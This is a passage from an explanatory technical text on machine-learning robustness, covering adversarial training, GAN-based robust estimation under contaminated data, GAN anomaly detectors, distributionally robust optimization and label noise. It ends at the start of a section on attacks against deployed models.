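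A simplified calculation suggests why the result varies. Suppose the core feature, the bird, has a strength of 1, and the background has a strength of 2 and agrees with the label 95% of the time. The background then contributes an average of 0.95 × 2 − 0.05 × 2 = 1.8 in favour of the correct label. A max-norm attack of 0.1 lowers each feature's average by 0.1, to 0.9 for the bird and 1.7 for the background. The background goes from 1.8 to 1.89 times as informative as the bird, so training on the attacked data encourages the classifier to use the background more.

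If the background instead has a strength of only 1 and agrees with the label 75% of the time, its average contribution is 0.5. The attack reduces that to 0.4, while the core feature again falls from 1 to 0.9. The ratio of background to core feature drops from 0.5 to 0.44, so the same attack now favors using the bird.

In the full analysis, max-norm perturbations improved accuracy on the shifted data when the bias was moderate, and also under strong bias when the core feature was easier to learn than the misleading one. They reduced accuracy when the bias was strong and the misleading feature was easier to learn. Euclidean perturbations showed no consistent benefit. Standard adversarial training, which uses new perturbations at every step, gave similar results.

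All of these experiments used artificial two-dimensional data. In real photographs, it is hard to measure how much simpler the background is to learn than the bird, so an engineer cannot yet use the theory to predict the effect on a given dataset. A more practical test is to collect photographs of water birds on land and compare the model's accuracy on them before and after adversarial training.

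## Generative adversarial networks and contaminated data

A generative adversarial network (GAN) can sometimes recover the distribution of the uncontaminated data from training data that contain outliers in the strict sense, but only if its two networks are suitably designed. An ordinary GAN learns to reproduce its training data, including the outliers.

### The GAN objective

The 2014 GAN trains both networks on a single quantity:

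min over G, max over D of [ average of log D(x) over real x + average of log(1 − D(G(z))) over random z ]

Here z is a list of random numbers, G(z) is what the generator makes from it, and D(x) is the probability the discriminator assigns to x being real. A discriminator that assigns 0.9 to real points and 0.1 to generated ones scores 2 × log 0.9, or −0.21. One that assigns 0.5 to every point scores −1.39. Training adjusts the discriminator to raise the score and the generator to lower it.

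Gao, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Robust Estimation and Generative Adversarial Nets*, applied this contest to a basic statistical problem, finding the centre of a cloud of points. Their generator draws a point from a normal distribution centred on zero and adds a vector η, its only learnable parameter. The discriminator is still a neural network. After training, η is the estimate of the centre.

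### Huber's contamination model

In 1964 the statistician Peter Huber proposed a simple model of bad data. Each point comes from the distribution of interest, P, with probability 1 − ε, and from an unknown distribution, Q, with probability ε:

data ~ (1 − ε) · P + ε · Q

In this section ε is the contaminated fraction, not a perturbation budget. Nothing limits Q, and nobody knows which points came from it.

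Suppose P is a normal distribution with mean 1 and standard deviation 1, and a fifth of the data come from a similar distribution centred at 10. The average of all the data is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 10 = 2.8. If the bad group is centred at t instead, the average is 0.8 + 0.2t, so it can be wrong by any amount. (Gao and colleagues print 0.2 + 0.8t, which swaps the weights.) The median is much closer to 1, at about 1.32, and stays there however far away the bad points move.

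No method can guarantee an error below 0.32 in this situation, even with unlimited data. Two normal distributions with means 0.64 apart overlap so much that contaminating a fifth of the data can make them indistinguishable. Any estimate of the mean must be off by at least 0.32 for one of them. A robust method can therefore limit the error that an arbitrary Q causes, but cannot always eliminate it.

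### Tukey's median

The median is harder than the average to extend to many dimensions. One option is to take the median of each coordinate separately. But if the data has 100 coordinates and the bad points are shifted in all of them, an error of 0.32 in each adds up to a Euclidean distance of 0.32 × √100, or 3.2.

John Tukey's version, from 1975, avoids this. Draw a plane through a candidate centre η and count the share of the data on one side. Then turn the plane through every possible direction and keep the smallest share, which is the candidate's depth:

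depth(η) = min over directions u of the share of points with u · (x − η) ≥ 0

Tukey's median is the point with the greatest depth. In one dimension it is the ordinary median.

Tukey's median resists outliers even when a fifth of the data is bad. With plenty of points, any plane through the true centre has at least 40% of the data on each side, because the good points split evenly. The same must hold for Tukey's median, since it is the point that maximises this minimum share. If a point lies d standard deviations from the true centre, the region beyond it contains at most all the bad points and the good points more than d standard deviations out in that direction. These can reach 40% of the data only if at least a quarter of the good points lie that far out, which requires d to be 0.67 or less. Tukey's median is therefore wrong by at most 0.67 standard deviations, whatever the number of dimensions.

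Searching over directions is hard in high dimensions. In 100 dimensions, trying only the directions whose components are all +1 or −1 would still mean checking 2¹⁰⁰ of them, or about 10³⁰. Even approximate algorithms take time that grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

### From counting points to training a discriminator

Gao and colleagues found that Tukey's median solves a kind of GAN problem. The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same event. Checking only some events gives a lower bound on this distance. Suppose we compare the data with a normal distribution centred on η and check only which side of a plane through η each point falls on. The normal distribution puts half its probability on each side, so the difference is the share of the data on the fuller side minus one half. In the example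 above, 77% of the data lie below η = 2.8, so the difference is 0.27. At η = 1.32, half the data lie on each side and the difference is zero.

Tukey's median is the η that makes the largest such difference as small as possible. The minimization is over centres η, and the maximization is over planes. Gao and colleagues derived a standard depth method for regression in the same way, as well as a method for covariance matrices that is closely related to an existing one.

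A count of points on one side of a plane changes in jumps, so it has no useful gradient. A neural network can replace the count with something smooth. The simplest discriminator has no hidden layer and computes

D(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(w·x + b)))

With large weights, this is close to 1 on one side of a plane and close to 0 on the other. If the objective is the average of D over the data minus its average over generated points, the result is a total-variation GAN. Gao and colleagues proved that its exact solution is, up to a constant factor, as accurate as any method can guarantee.

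### Why the usual GAN needs a hidden layer

The original GAN objective, which uses logarithms, corresponds to another measure of difference, the Jensen-Shannon divergence. With the same simple discriminator, this objective gives no protection against outliers.

This follows from a proposition about discriminators of the form D(x) = sigmoid(w · g(x)), where g(x) is a fixed list of features and the sigmoid is the S-shaped function above. Such a discriminator can do better than always outputting one half if and only if the average of g(x) differs between the real and generated points.

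The proof treats the score as a function of w. At w = 0, the discriminator outputs one half for every input, and the slope of the score is half the difference between the two averages of g. If the averages are equal, the slope is zero, so the score is at its maximum because it is a concave function of w (it curves downwards everywhere). If the averages differ, some small change in w raises the score.

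Without a hidden layer, the features are the coordinates of x and a constant. The generator can therefore make the discriminator useless by moving the generator's centre to the mean of the data, 2.8. Most of the real points still lie below 2.8, but the few at 10 are much farther from it, so the deviations cancel in the average. This argument does not apply to the total-variation objective, because that objective is not concave in w. A steep discriminator can still use the fact that more real points lie below 2.8 than above it.

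A hidden layer changes the features. For example, a hidden unit that computes 1/(1 + e^(−(x − 5))) outputs 0.018 at x = 1, 0.993 at x = 10 and almost exactly 1 at x = 1,000, so moving an outlier from 10 to 1,000 hardly affects the average that the generator has to match. One bell curve cannot match two separate groups on all such features, and when the bad group is small and far away, the best compromise is to fit the good one. In a one-dimensional test by Gao and colleagues, the estimate drifted away from 1 as the bad group moved out, then returned to 1 as the group moved farther.

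For discriminators with one hidden layer of bounded units, Gao and colleagues proved that, with high probability,

squared error ≤ C · max( p/n, ε² )

where p is the number of dimensions, n is the number of points and C is a constant. The first term is the usual sampling error and shrinks as data accumulate. The second is the unavoidable cost of contamination, and it does not grow with the number of dimensions. With 100 dimensions, 50,000 points and 20% contamination, the terms are 0.002 and 0.04, so collecting more data would not improve the guarantee.

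The generator's simplicity matters as much as the discriminator's hidden layer. This generator can produce only a single normal distribution, so it cannot also reproduce a separate cluster of outliers. A generator flexible enough to produce photographs could learn to reproduce both the main data and the outliers, and in the ideal case described in 2014 it would. The theorem therefore gives no reason to expect an image GAN to ignore mislabelled or corrupt images.

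### Experiments with contaminated data

In one test, Gao and colleagues used 50,000 points in 100 dimensions, with 20% of them in a cluster shifted by 5 in every coordinate. The discriminator had 20 hidden units. Training started from the coordinate-by-coordinate median and took five discriminator steps for each generator step.

The Jensen-Shannon GAN's estimate was 0.053 from the true mean. The average of all the data would have been off by about 10, and the average of the 40,000 good points alone by about 0.05, so the GAN removed nearly all the effect of the contamination.

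Two methods designed for this problem did less well. Iterative filtering, which repeatedly finds the direction of greatest variance and deletes the most extreme points along it, had an error of 0.147. It relies on the fact that bad points cannot move the average far without increasing the variance in some direction, as *The Broader Landscape of Robustness in Algorithmic Statistics* (2024) explains. In this test, the variance towards the bad cluster is about 400, compared with 1 elsewhere. Dimension halving had an error of 0.323. It takes a weighted average in the directions with little variance, where outliers have done little damage, and repeats the procedure on the remaining directions.

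However, this contamination was easy to spot because the bad cluster was 50 units from the true mean, while good points in 100 dimensions typically lie about 10 units from it. Deleting every distant point would have worked too. Another set of experiments, with five hidden units and the same 20% contamination, shows how the error depends on the cluster's distance from the true mean. The errors of the plain average are calculated from the shift.

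| Distance of bad cluster from true mean | Plain average | Jensen-Shannon GAN | Total-variation GAN, no hidden layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.40 | 0.328 | 0.328 |
| 5 | 1.0 | 0.123 | 0.399 |
| 10 | 2.0 | 0.058 | 0.133 |
| 50 | 10 | 0.059 | 10.6 |

The Jensen-Shannon GAN did very well at a distance of 10, where the bad points are much less obvious. At a distance of 2 it was only slightly better than taking the average.

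Iterative filtering had the lowest error when only 5% of the data were contaminated and the contaminated cluster was 5 units away. Its error was 0.053, compared with 0.081 for dimension halving, 0.091 for the total-variation GAN and 0.139 for the Jensen-Shannon GAN. Filtering had an advantage, because the researchers supplied it with the contaminated fraction, which the GANs did not need.

The GAN's advantage was clearest when the uncontaminated data were not normally distributed. Gao and colleagues drew these data from a Cauchy distribution, whose tails are so heavy that it has no mean, and replaced the generator with one that could learn the shape of the tails. In 50 dimensions with 20% contamination, the GAN's errors in locating the centre were between 0.05 and 0.08, compared with 0.10 to 0.17 for filtering and 0.35 to 0.49 for dimension halving.

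### Why the total-variation GAN failed

The total-variation GAN has the same theoretical guarantee as the Jensen-Shannon GAN, but its error on the distant cluster was 2.77 with a hidden layer and 10.6 without one. The guarantee applies to the exact solution of the min-max problem, which training did not find.

The one-dimensional example shows how this happens. Suppose the generator starts at the correct centre, η = 1. The best discriminator then has a positive weight w, because the only difference is that a fifth of the real points lie far to the right. The generator responds by moving right. By η = 5 it is to the right of most of the real data, and the best discriminator would now have a negative weight. A threshold at 3 would separate the two sets well, since 78% of real points and only 2% of generated points lie below it, a difference of 0.76.

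But the discriminator still has a positive weight and a threshold around 7.5, where the difference is only 0.19. To reach the better solution, the weight w would have to pass through zero, where the discriminator outputs one half for every point and the difference vanishes. Gradient ascent only moves in directions that increase the difference, so it doesn't get past zero. The discriminator therefore continues to reward movement to the right, and the generator moves farther from the truth. When the two groups are close together, the misleading signal fades before the generator has gone far.

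### Covariance matrices and easier training

Estimating the spread of the good data requires a more capable discriminator than estimating their centre. *Generative Adversarial Nets for Robust Scatter Estimation* (Gao, Yao and Zhu, 2019) studies covariance matrices, which record how much each coordinate varies and how pairs of coordinates vary together. It proves an error rate of the same form, but shows that the discriminator needs at least one hidden layer if its units have an adjustable offset, and at least two if they don't. A sigmoid unit without an offset has an average output of one half on any symmetric cloud centred on zero, whether the cloud is narrow or wide, so a single layer of such units cannot be used to measure spread.

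Wang and Tan (2021), in *Tractable and Near-Optimal Adversarial Algorithms for Robust Estimation in Contaminated Gaussian Models*, addressed the training problem by replacing the neural discriminator with a weighted sum of hinge functions, each flat up to one of five fixed points and rising after it, and products of pairs of these functions. For suitable objectives, the score is then concave in the discriminator's weights, so an ordinary optimiser can find the best discriminator for any given generator. This avoids the kind of local optimum that trapped the total-variation GAN. There is still no such guarantee for finding the best generator.

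The simpler discriminator can give a weaker error guarantee. By one measure of error in the covariance matrix, the contamination term in Wang and Tan's bound is ε√p, where p is the number of dimensions, while the best possible is ε. With 100 dimensions, their term is ten times as large. If error is instead measured by the single worst entry of the matrix, one of their methods achieves the best possible rate.

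Wang and Tan also point out a weakness in the earlier theory. The proofs for neural discriminators limit the discriminator's confidence by an amount that depends on ε. With this limit, the guarantee holds even for a measure of difference that is not robust when minimised exactly, so the limit may account for much of the proven robustness. The first GAN paper has a similar limit in its theorem, but Gao and colleagues did not find it necessary in their experiments and argued that it would make the results worse when the bad points are far away. The procedure in the theorem therefore differs somewhat from the one in the experiments.

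The design of the network also affects the error. In 200 dimensions, the Jensen-Shannon GAN's error was 0.091 with two hidden layers of 100 and 20 units, 0.157 with a single layer of 20 and 0.306 with a single layer of 100. With real data, the true mean is unknown, so it is impossible to tell directly which network came closest. Gao and colleagues suggest fixing each candidate estimate, training its discriminator a little longer and choosing the candidate that is hardest to distinguish from the data. They propose this for choosing settings such as step sizes, but it is less clear that scores from networks of different designs are comparable.

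### Robust estimation without GANs

Other methods have improved since 2019. *Robust High-Dimensional Mean Estimation With Low Data Size, an Empirical Study* (Anderson and Phillips, 2025) compared many estimators, none of them a GAN, on datasets with few points for their number of dimensions. With 500 points in 500 dimensions and 10% contamination, the plain average had an error of 2.47, and the original version of iterative filtering had an error of 13.49. With so few points, even clean data vary a lot in some direction by chance, and the filter treats this variation as contamination and keeps deleting good points. Raising the filter's threshold to allow for chance variation cut the error to 1.07, about what the good points alone would give, and the calculation took 0.2 seconds.

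Researchers have also made progress by assuming milder contamination. *Efficient Multivariate Robust Mean Estimation Under Mean-Shift Contamination* (Diakonikolas, Iakovidis and colleagues, 2025) assumes that each bad point has the same random noise as the good ones but an arbitrary centre. With enough data, its algorithm can then efficiently estimate the true mean to any accuracy, which is impossible under Huber's model. The clusters in the table above satisfy this assumption, so they are not the worst contamination that Huber's model allows.

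Corrected filtering therefore looks like the better first choice for estimating a mean from roughly normal data, because it is fast and has no adversarial training to stabilise. The GAN is more attractive when the data have heavy tails or the contaminated fraction is unknown.

### GANs that flag anomalies

GANs can also detect unusual inputs after training. These are mostly out-of-distribution inputs, such as a scan of a diseased eye given to a model trained only on scans of healthy eyes. The training data are assumed to be clean.

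Thomas Schlegl and colleagues introduced the first such method, AnoGAN, in 2017 and tested it on retinal scans. Li, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable, Explainable and Provably Robust Anomaly Detection with One-Step Flow Matching*, describe how it works:

1. Train a GAN on normal images only.
2. For each new image, start with a random input z and use gradient steps to change z until G(z) resembles the image as closely as possible.
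3. Compute an anomaly score from the remaining pixel differences and from a discriminator term that measures how well G(z) fits the normal images.

If the generator can produce only healthy retinas, its closest match to a diseased one will lack the disease, and the pixel differences show a doctor where to look. Step 2 is slow because it runs a new optimisation for every image. A later version, f-AnoGAN, avoids this by training a third network, an encoder, to estimate z in one pass. GANomaly, from 2018, instead encodes an image, reconstructs it, encodes the reconstruction and compares the two codes.

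These methods depend on the model reconstructing normal features well and abnormal ones badly. Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *MedIAnomaly*, describe how either condition can fail. A model may generalise well enough to reproduce a lesion, which then goes unnoticed, or it may blur the edges of healthy tissue, which causes false alarms.

The discriminator alone is a poor detector because it learns to separate real points only from generated ones. If training succeeds completely, it outputs one half for every input, so it cannot distinguish outliers from other points.

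### Generated outliers

Yezheng Liu and colleagues therefore changed the generator's purpose in SO-GAAL, published in 2019. The generator makes potential outliers, and the discriminator learns a boundary around the real data. Li and colleagues explain that detection can get worse once the generator imitates the real data too well, because the discriminator then learns to reject normal points. MO-GAAL uses several generators, each assigned to a different part of the data, to keep the artificial outliers varied.

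Kimin Lee and colleagues applied a similar idea to classifiers in 2018. They trained a generator to produce images that the discriminator classifies as real but for which the classifier assigns about the same probability to every class. These objectives compete, and images that satisfy both lie near the edge of the training distribution. The classifier is trained at the same time to give uncertain predictions on these images, as in outlier exposure, which uses a large collection of real images instead. The method is useful when no suitable collection exists, but its results depend on keeping three networks in balance.

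### How GAN detectors compare with newer methods

Cai and colleagues tested 30 detectors on seven sets of medical images. The table gives each detector's average AUROC, calculated from their results. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 50%. An autoencoder is a network that compresses an image and rebuilds it, and a diffusion model learns to remove noise.

| Detector | Type | Mean AUROC | Tissue slides only |
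|---|---|---|---|
| GANomaly | GAN | 68.6% | 50.2% |
| AE | plain autoencoder | 69.0% | 36.8% |
| f-AnoGAN | GAN | 74.6% | 42.5% |
| AE-U | autoencoder that estimates its own uncertainty | 78.9% | 60.6% |
| AutoDDPM | diffusion model | 79.6% | 80.7% |
| AE-PL | autoencoder that compares features from a pretrained network | 82.0% | 76.1% |

f-AnoGAN beat the plain autoencoder by about six points, but it also had twelve times as many parameters. AE-U was better still, with the same small network as the plain autoencoder. On microscope slides of tissue, neither GAN was meaningfully better than guessing. f-AnoGAN was also poor at locating brain tumours within a scan. On a measure of overlap with the true tumour, it scored 28.5%, while simply treating bright pixels as abnormal scored 58.7%.

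Some of the earlier evidence for GAN detectors came from weak comparisons. On a public set of retinal scans, published AUROC figures were 83.0% for an autoencoder, 85.1% for f-AnoGAN and 90.5% for GANomaly. A plain autoencoder built by Cai and colleagues reached 96.4% on the same dataset, which suggests that the earlier autoencoder was badly built.

GANs have no obvious advantage on tabular data either. Li and colleagues compared 45 detectors on 47 tabular datasets, training them on normal examples only. Their own method came first, so the ranking calls for some caution, but none of the next three was a GAN. One was kernel density estimation, a classical technique that scores a point by how many training points lie near it. Li and colleagues attribute the GAN detectors' weaker results to unstable min-max training, which newer generative models avoid.

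In 2026, researchers still include GANs in comparisons, often as older baselines for diffusion models. *FirstDiff* (2026) uses MAD-GAN as a baseline on sensor readings, and *Diffuse to Detect* (2026) uses GANomaly on measurements of computer chips. Diffusion models do not always outperform older methods. On one of the chip datasets, two diffusion-based detectors had AUROCs of 56.3% and 57.8%, while a one-class support vector machine, a method from 1999, reached 63.1%.

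## Why resisting attacks and ignoring outliers call for different training

The GAN estimators in the previous section fit most of the data and ignore the rest. Adversarial training does nearly the reverse. It finds the inputs on which a model does worst and trains on those, which usually include mislabelled images. An engineer dealing with both label errors and attackers may therefore find that a remedy for one problem makes the other worse.

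### The order of moves

Blanchet, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization and Robust Statistics*, trace the conflict to timing. Distributionally robust optimization (DRO) prepares a model for data that will change after training. It starts from a set B of distributions within a stated distance of the observed data, and looks for the parameters θ with the smallest loss on the worst distribution Q in that set:

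min over θ of [ max over Q in B of the average loss under Q ]

Adversarial training also has this form, with an opponent who may change each input within the perturbation budget. The learner chooses a model first and the opponent responds to it, so the learner has to plan for the worst changes the budget allows.

Robust statistics, the field of Huber and Tukey, deals with data that somebody has already corrupted. Here the opponent moved first and cannot react to the model, which will go on to face clean data. It makes sense for the learner to ask what the data looked like before the corruption. If R is the set of plausible clean versions, the problem becomes

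min over θ of [ min over Q in R of the average loss under Q ]

The learner now chooses both the parameters and the version of the data that suits them best. Blanchet and colleagues call this approach optimistic.

### One outlier among five points

Suppose we want a single number θ to represent the points 0, 1, 2, 3 and 100, and the loss is the squared distance from θ to each point. The average, 21.2, minimizes the total loss. Now suppose that one point may disappear, leaving four with equal weight.

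If an opponent removes the point after seeing θ, it does the most damage by removing the point closest to θ. The learner's best answer is then 25.75. The closest point to 25.75 is 3, so the opponent removes 3, and 25.75 is the average of the remaining points, 0, 1, 2 and 100, which minimizes the loss on them. If the learner removes the point instead, it removes 100 and answers 1.5.

Both problems allow the same distributions, but replacing "max" with "min" moves the answer from 25.75 to 1.5. The cautious learner's answer is farther from the bulk of the data than the plain average is. In *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Adversarial Data Contamination*, Li, Diakonikolas and Diakonikolas (2025) discuss a common form of DRO that minimises the average loss over the worst-fitting share of the data. They call it the opposite of robust estimation because it gives weight only to the points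 that a robust method would treat as possible outliers.

### When the points can move

The example makes it tempting to conclude that planning for the worst always draws a model towards outliers. But suppose the opponent cannot remove points and may instead shift each of them by up to 10. The opponent will move every point directly away from θ, so the loss on a point x becomes

(|θ − x| + 10)² = |θ − x|² + 20·|θ − x| + 100

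The average minimises the first term, and the median, which is 2, minimises the second. The best compromise is 15.2, which is closer to most of the data than the average is. If the opponent is allowed to shift points farther, the second term gets more weight, and once the limit reaches 96, the best answer is exactly the median.

Optimism can also make the answer worse. If the learner may shift each point by up to 10, it moves them all towards θ, the second term changes sign, and the best answer is 27.2, which is worse than making no adjustment. If it may instead divide the same total movement of 50 freely among the points, it uses all of it to move the outlier from 100 to 50, and the best answer is 11.2.

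*Automatic Outlier Rectification via Optimal Transport* (Blanchet, Li and colleagues, 2024) turns this into a method. The learner incurs a penalty for moving points, and the penalty grows more and more slowly with distance. With a square-root penalty, for example, moving a point four times as far only doubles the penalty, which favours moving a few points a long way. In a line-fitting test with this kind of penalty, the method moved only the outliers and found the right line. With a squared-distance penalty, it pulled all the points towards one another and found the wrong line, whatever limit was set on the penalty.

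Min-max training can make a model more or less sensitive to outliers, depending on what the adversary is allowed to change, and min-min training helps only if the corrections it allows resemble the actual corruption.

### Timing or assumptions?

Chan, Van Parys and Bennouna (2024) explain this differently in *From Distributional Robustness to Robust Statistics*. They argue that DRO emphasises large losses because it usually assumes nothing about the true distribution. Without such an assumption, the 100 could be genuine, and if one value in five really is that large, 1.5 is a bad answer. We can call the 100 an error only if we assume something about clean data, such as that it is normally distributed with a standard deviation of about 1.

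Chan and colleagues study the smallest set of distributions that contains the true one with a given reliability. They prove that, when up to a fixed fraction of the data may be corrupt, a known DRO set is already the smallest possible. Its pessimism is therefore unavoidable without further assumptions. The set has to include distributions that put some probability on an arbitrarily extreme point, so if the loss has no upper limit, the worst case is infinite. Knowing which family the true distribution belongs to rules out most of these extreme cases. For a class of one-parameter families common in robust statistics, the resulting range of estimates is never wider than a range based on Huber's classical estimator.

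They also object that min-min problems don't inherently protect against outliers. Supporters usually defend these problems by showing that they reproduce methods already known to be robust, such as the median. The answer of 27.2 above suggests that the objection is justified. Blanchet and colleagues cite one direct guarantee, in which a min-min estimator of the mean achieves the best possible error rate. But it requires the clean data to have light tails, and it restricts R to distributions whose mean hardly changes when a small fraction of the data is removed. That is an assumption about clean data, so the guarantee fits Chan's explanation rather well.

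The two explanations seem largely compatible. Timing determines which data the model must handle, and assumptions determine whether the learner can recognise the points it should ignore.

### Does adversarial training make label errors worse?

In classification, the usual outlier is an image with the wrong label. *FrameShield* (2025), a paper on detecting unusual events in video, argues that adversarial training makes wrong labels more harmful. The attack changes each input to raise the loss on its given label. If that label is wrong, the change makes the input a clearer example of its true class, and the model then has to learn the wrong label for it.

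This mechanism is plausible, but another works against it. In logistic regression, an example's influence on the weights is proportional to 1/(1 + e^(−z)), where z is the expression inside the softplus. Suppose a correctly labelled image has a score of 5 in favour of its label, and a mislabelled one has a score of 5 against it. In ordinary training, this factor is 0.0067 for the first image and 0.993 for the second, so the mislabelled image has 148 times as much influence. With the classifier from the earlier sections, whose score an attacker can shift by 5, the factors become 0.5 and nearly 1. The mislabelled image now has only twice as much influence, because adversarial training has made the correctly labelled one hard as well. This resembles the five-point example with shifts, where the opponent's moves gave the ordinary points more influence.

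Hu and colleagues measured the effect by giving a random share of training images a random wrong label. When 20% of the labels were wrong, the accuracy of a small CIFAR-10 network trained adversarially at a budget of 2/255 fell from 73.5% to 46.8% under PGD and from 89.8% to 61.1% on clean images. With ordinary training, clean accuracy dropped at least as much, from 92.5% to 62.2%, with only 10% of the labels wrong. These figures are therefore no evidence that adversarial training is more fragile than ordinary training.

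The size of the drop also depends heavily on the network. A much larger network, a Wide ResNet, reached 79.0% accuracy under PGD after adversarial training with 20% wrong labels, which is higher than the small network reached with correct labels.

### Ignoring the largest losses

Hu and colleagues proposed Outlier Robust Adversarial Training (ORAT) to handle both problems in one loss. At each update, PGD first perturbs every image in the batch. ORAT then in effect ranks the perturbed images by their loss, from the largest, ℓ₍₁₎, to the smallest, ℓ₍ₙ₎, and averages only the middle of the list:

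training loss = ( ℓ₍ₘ₊₁₎ + … + ℓ₍ₖ₎ ) / (k − m)

ORAT drops the m largest losses because they may come from errors, and the n − k smallest because they probably come from easy images in the majority group, which would otherwise outweigh rarer ones. Suppose five images have losses of 6.0, 1.0, 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1. Ordinary adversarial training minimises their average, 1.56, most of which comes from the first image. With m = 1 and k = 4, the opponent still chooses the perturbations, but ORAT minimises the average of only the middle three losses, 0.57.

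Sorting the whole training set at every step would be slow, so the program learns two thresholds and skips any image whose loss falls outside them. This adds almost no time to adversarial training.

The table shows accuracy under AutoAttack after training with 20% random label errors. MAIL is an adversarial training method that does the opposite of ORAT and gives extra weight to the images that are easiest to attack.

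| Dataset | Budget | MAIL | Ordinary adversarial training | ORAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.2 | 93.80% | 93.23% | 95.05% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | 40.39% | 44.56% | 45.59% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 18.95% | 23.06% | 23.35% |
| CIFAR-100 | 2/255 | 13.67% | 17.11% | 19.74% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 7.29% | 9.89% | 12.22% |

On the photographs, concentrating on vulnerable images clearly hurt accuracy, as the five-point example suggests. Ignoring the largest losses helped slightly. The gain on CIFAR-100 is probably not luck. In ten runs with 40% wrong labels, ORAT averaged 21.5% accuracy under PGD, compared with 17.0% for ordinary adversarial training, with standard deviations of half a point or less. Tuning could explain the small gains on CIFAR-10, since Hu and colleagues searched for good values of m and k, two settings that ordinary adversarial training doesn't have.

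ORAT also probably does not work by removing label errors. In the CIFAR-10 runs with 20% noise, about 10,000 of the 50,000 labels were wrong, but m was only 300, so at least 97% of the errors stayed in the loss at any one time. With 30% noise and a budget of 2/255, the chosen m was 10, although a method that successfully filtered out bad labels should discard more of them as their number grows.

ORAT's largest reported gain was with the Wide ResNet at 8/255, where it raised accuracy under PGD from 50.8% to 63.9%. Under the CW attack, named after Carlini and Wagner, accuracy rose only from 50.9% to 53.5%. The ordinary network was about equally accurate under both attacks, but the ORAT network was about ten points less accurate under CW, so PGD probably overestimates how robust ORAT made it.

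Hu and colleagues also proved that, for two classes, minimising the ORAT loss leads towards the fewest possible errors under attack. The theorem assumes that some classifier makes no errors under attack. Random label errors rule that out, because no classifier can match labels assigned at random. The proof therefore has little bearing on the situation for which they designed the method.

### Rare examples and errors

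Hu and colleagues tried deleting the bad examples first and then training adversarially on the rest. They used CIFAR-100 with 20% wrong labels and removed the images on which an ordinary classifier had the largest losses. Accuracy under PGD was 19.2%, compared with 18.5% without any deletion and 22.2% for ORAT. They suspect that the filter also removed good images, which would leave the network with less to learn from.

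A large loss shows only that the model's prediction is far from the label. Suppose that 1% of the people who contributed to a set of digits write their 7s with a crossbar. Early in training, these 7s may have losses as large as those of 1s that an annotator labelled "7" by mistake. A method that drops the examples with the largest losses may drop the crossed 7s, and one that emphasises those examples will also emphasise the mislabelled 1s. Chan's objection applies here because the two can't be told apart by their loss alone.

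Other information can sometimes help distinguish rare but correctly labeled images from mislabeled ones. Crossed 7s resemble one another and carry the same label, whereas random mistakes are scattered across the classes. But an annotator who always confuses the same two digits produces errors as consistent as a rare style of handwriting, so somebody may have to look at the images. *Enhanced Sample Selection with Confidence Tracking* (2025) tracks a network's confidence to identify images that are hard to learn but correctly labeled.

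Adversarial procedures can also help a model forget mislabelled examples. *Learning to Forget with Information Divergence Reweighted Objectives for Noisy Labels* (2025) presents ANTIDOTE, which relaxes the expected loss over a neighbourhood of the data distribution and solves the resulting problem with loss functions trained adversarially. As training proceeds, the method in effect identifies the mislabelled examples and forgets them. The opponent is a computational tool, much like a GAN's discriminator, and does not represent an attacker.

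### Methods that combine both aims

Recent work on combining robustness to outliers with robustness to changes after training mostly handles the two in separate steps. Li and colleagues propose two checks for any combined method. With no change after training, it should reduce to ordinary outlier-robust learning, and with no outliers, to ordinary distributionally robust optimization. They show that an earlier method, which put both problems into a single min-max set, fails the first check because it turns into a variant of the worst-share objective that emphasises outliers as the allowed change shrinks to zero.

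Their own method assumes that an adversary has replaced a fraction of the training points, and that inputs may later move by a limited average distance ρ. For linear models with suitable losses, the worst-case loss over all such movements equals the ordinary loss plus a penalty on the weights. In logistic regression, with distances measured in the max norm, the penalty is ρ‖w‖₁. Goodfellow's 2014 loss has a similar term inside the softplus, where its effect fades as the model classifies examples more confidently. Here the penalty is outside the softplus and doesn't fade, because an adversary limited only in average movement can leave most inputs alone and move a few far enough to change even confident classifications.

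The formula no longer contains an opponent, only a loss to minimise on corrupted data. Each step of the algorithm uses a robust estimator, rather than a plain average, to compute a weighted average of the inputs. Li and colleagues prove that the resulting error grows at most with the square root of the corrupted fraction, so quadrupling that fraction doubles the bound. The guarantee does not extend to deep networks.

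Kim, Jo and Chae (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Survival Models under Subpopulation Shift and Outlier Contamination*, put the optimistic and pessimistic steps one inside the other:

min over θ of [ min over Q′ of [ max over Q of the average loss under Q ] ]

Q′ is a cleaned version of the data, and Q is a subgroup of Q′. When the loss is a sum over separate examples, this means discarding a fixed share of the examples, those with the largest losses, and then concentrating on the hardest of the rest. Survival models, which predict how long patients will live, are more complicated because their usual loss compares each patient with everyone still alive at the time. Kim and colleagues therefore adjust all the patients' weights gradually, by gradient steps.

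In a simulation, 90% of the training records came from a majority group, 8% from a minority and 2% from outliers. Each model's score was the share of patient pairs it ranked in the right order, where guessing gives 0.5. For the worse-served group, a standard model scored about 0.55 and the combined method about 0.70. When Kim and colleagues switched off the discarding step, performance fluctuated wildly during training.

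Results on real patient data with artificial outliers added were mixed. In a breast cancer dataset, one set of linear models scored 0.613 for the worst-served group with the combined method, 0.574 with DRO alone, 0.562 with outlier-robust training alone and 0.501 with standard training. In a second dataset, the scores were 0.631, 0.626, 0.611 and 0.618 respectively, too close to distinguish given the variation between runs. The combined method also predicted survival probabilities less accurately than the standard model in that dataset.

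In the simulation, the method discarded 5% of the data although only 2% were outliers, so it must have discarded some good records. The minority made up 8% of the data, which was large enough for some of it to remain. If it had made up only 3%, the discarding step might have removed all of it before the pessimistic step could protect it.

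## Attacks on models in use

Most published robust accuracies were measured against an attacker who has the model's parameters and can send it any numerical input. People who attack a deployed model usually have neither advantage. The company that runs the model keeps the parameters private, so outsiders cannot compute the input gradient. It may also limit the number of queries or return only a label. If the model's input comes from a camera, an attacker can change only the objects in front of the camera, and distance, angle and lighting will alter how the attacker's pattern appears. Other software may check the model's output before a car brakes or a payment goes through.

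### Transfer

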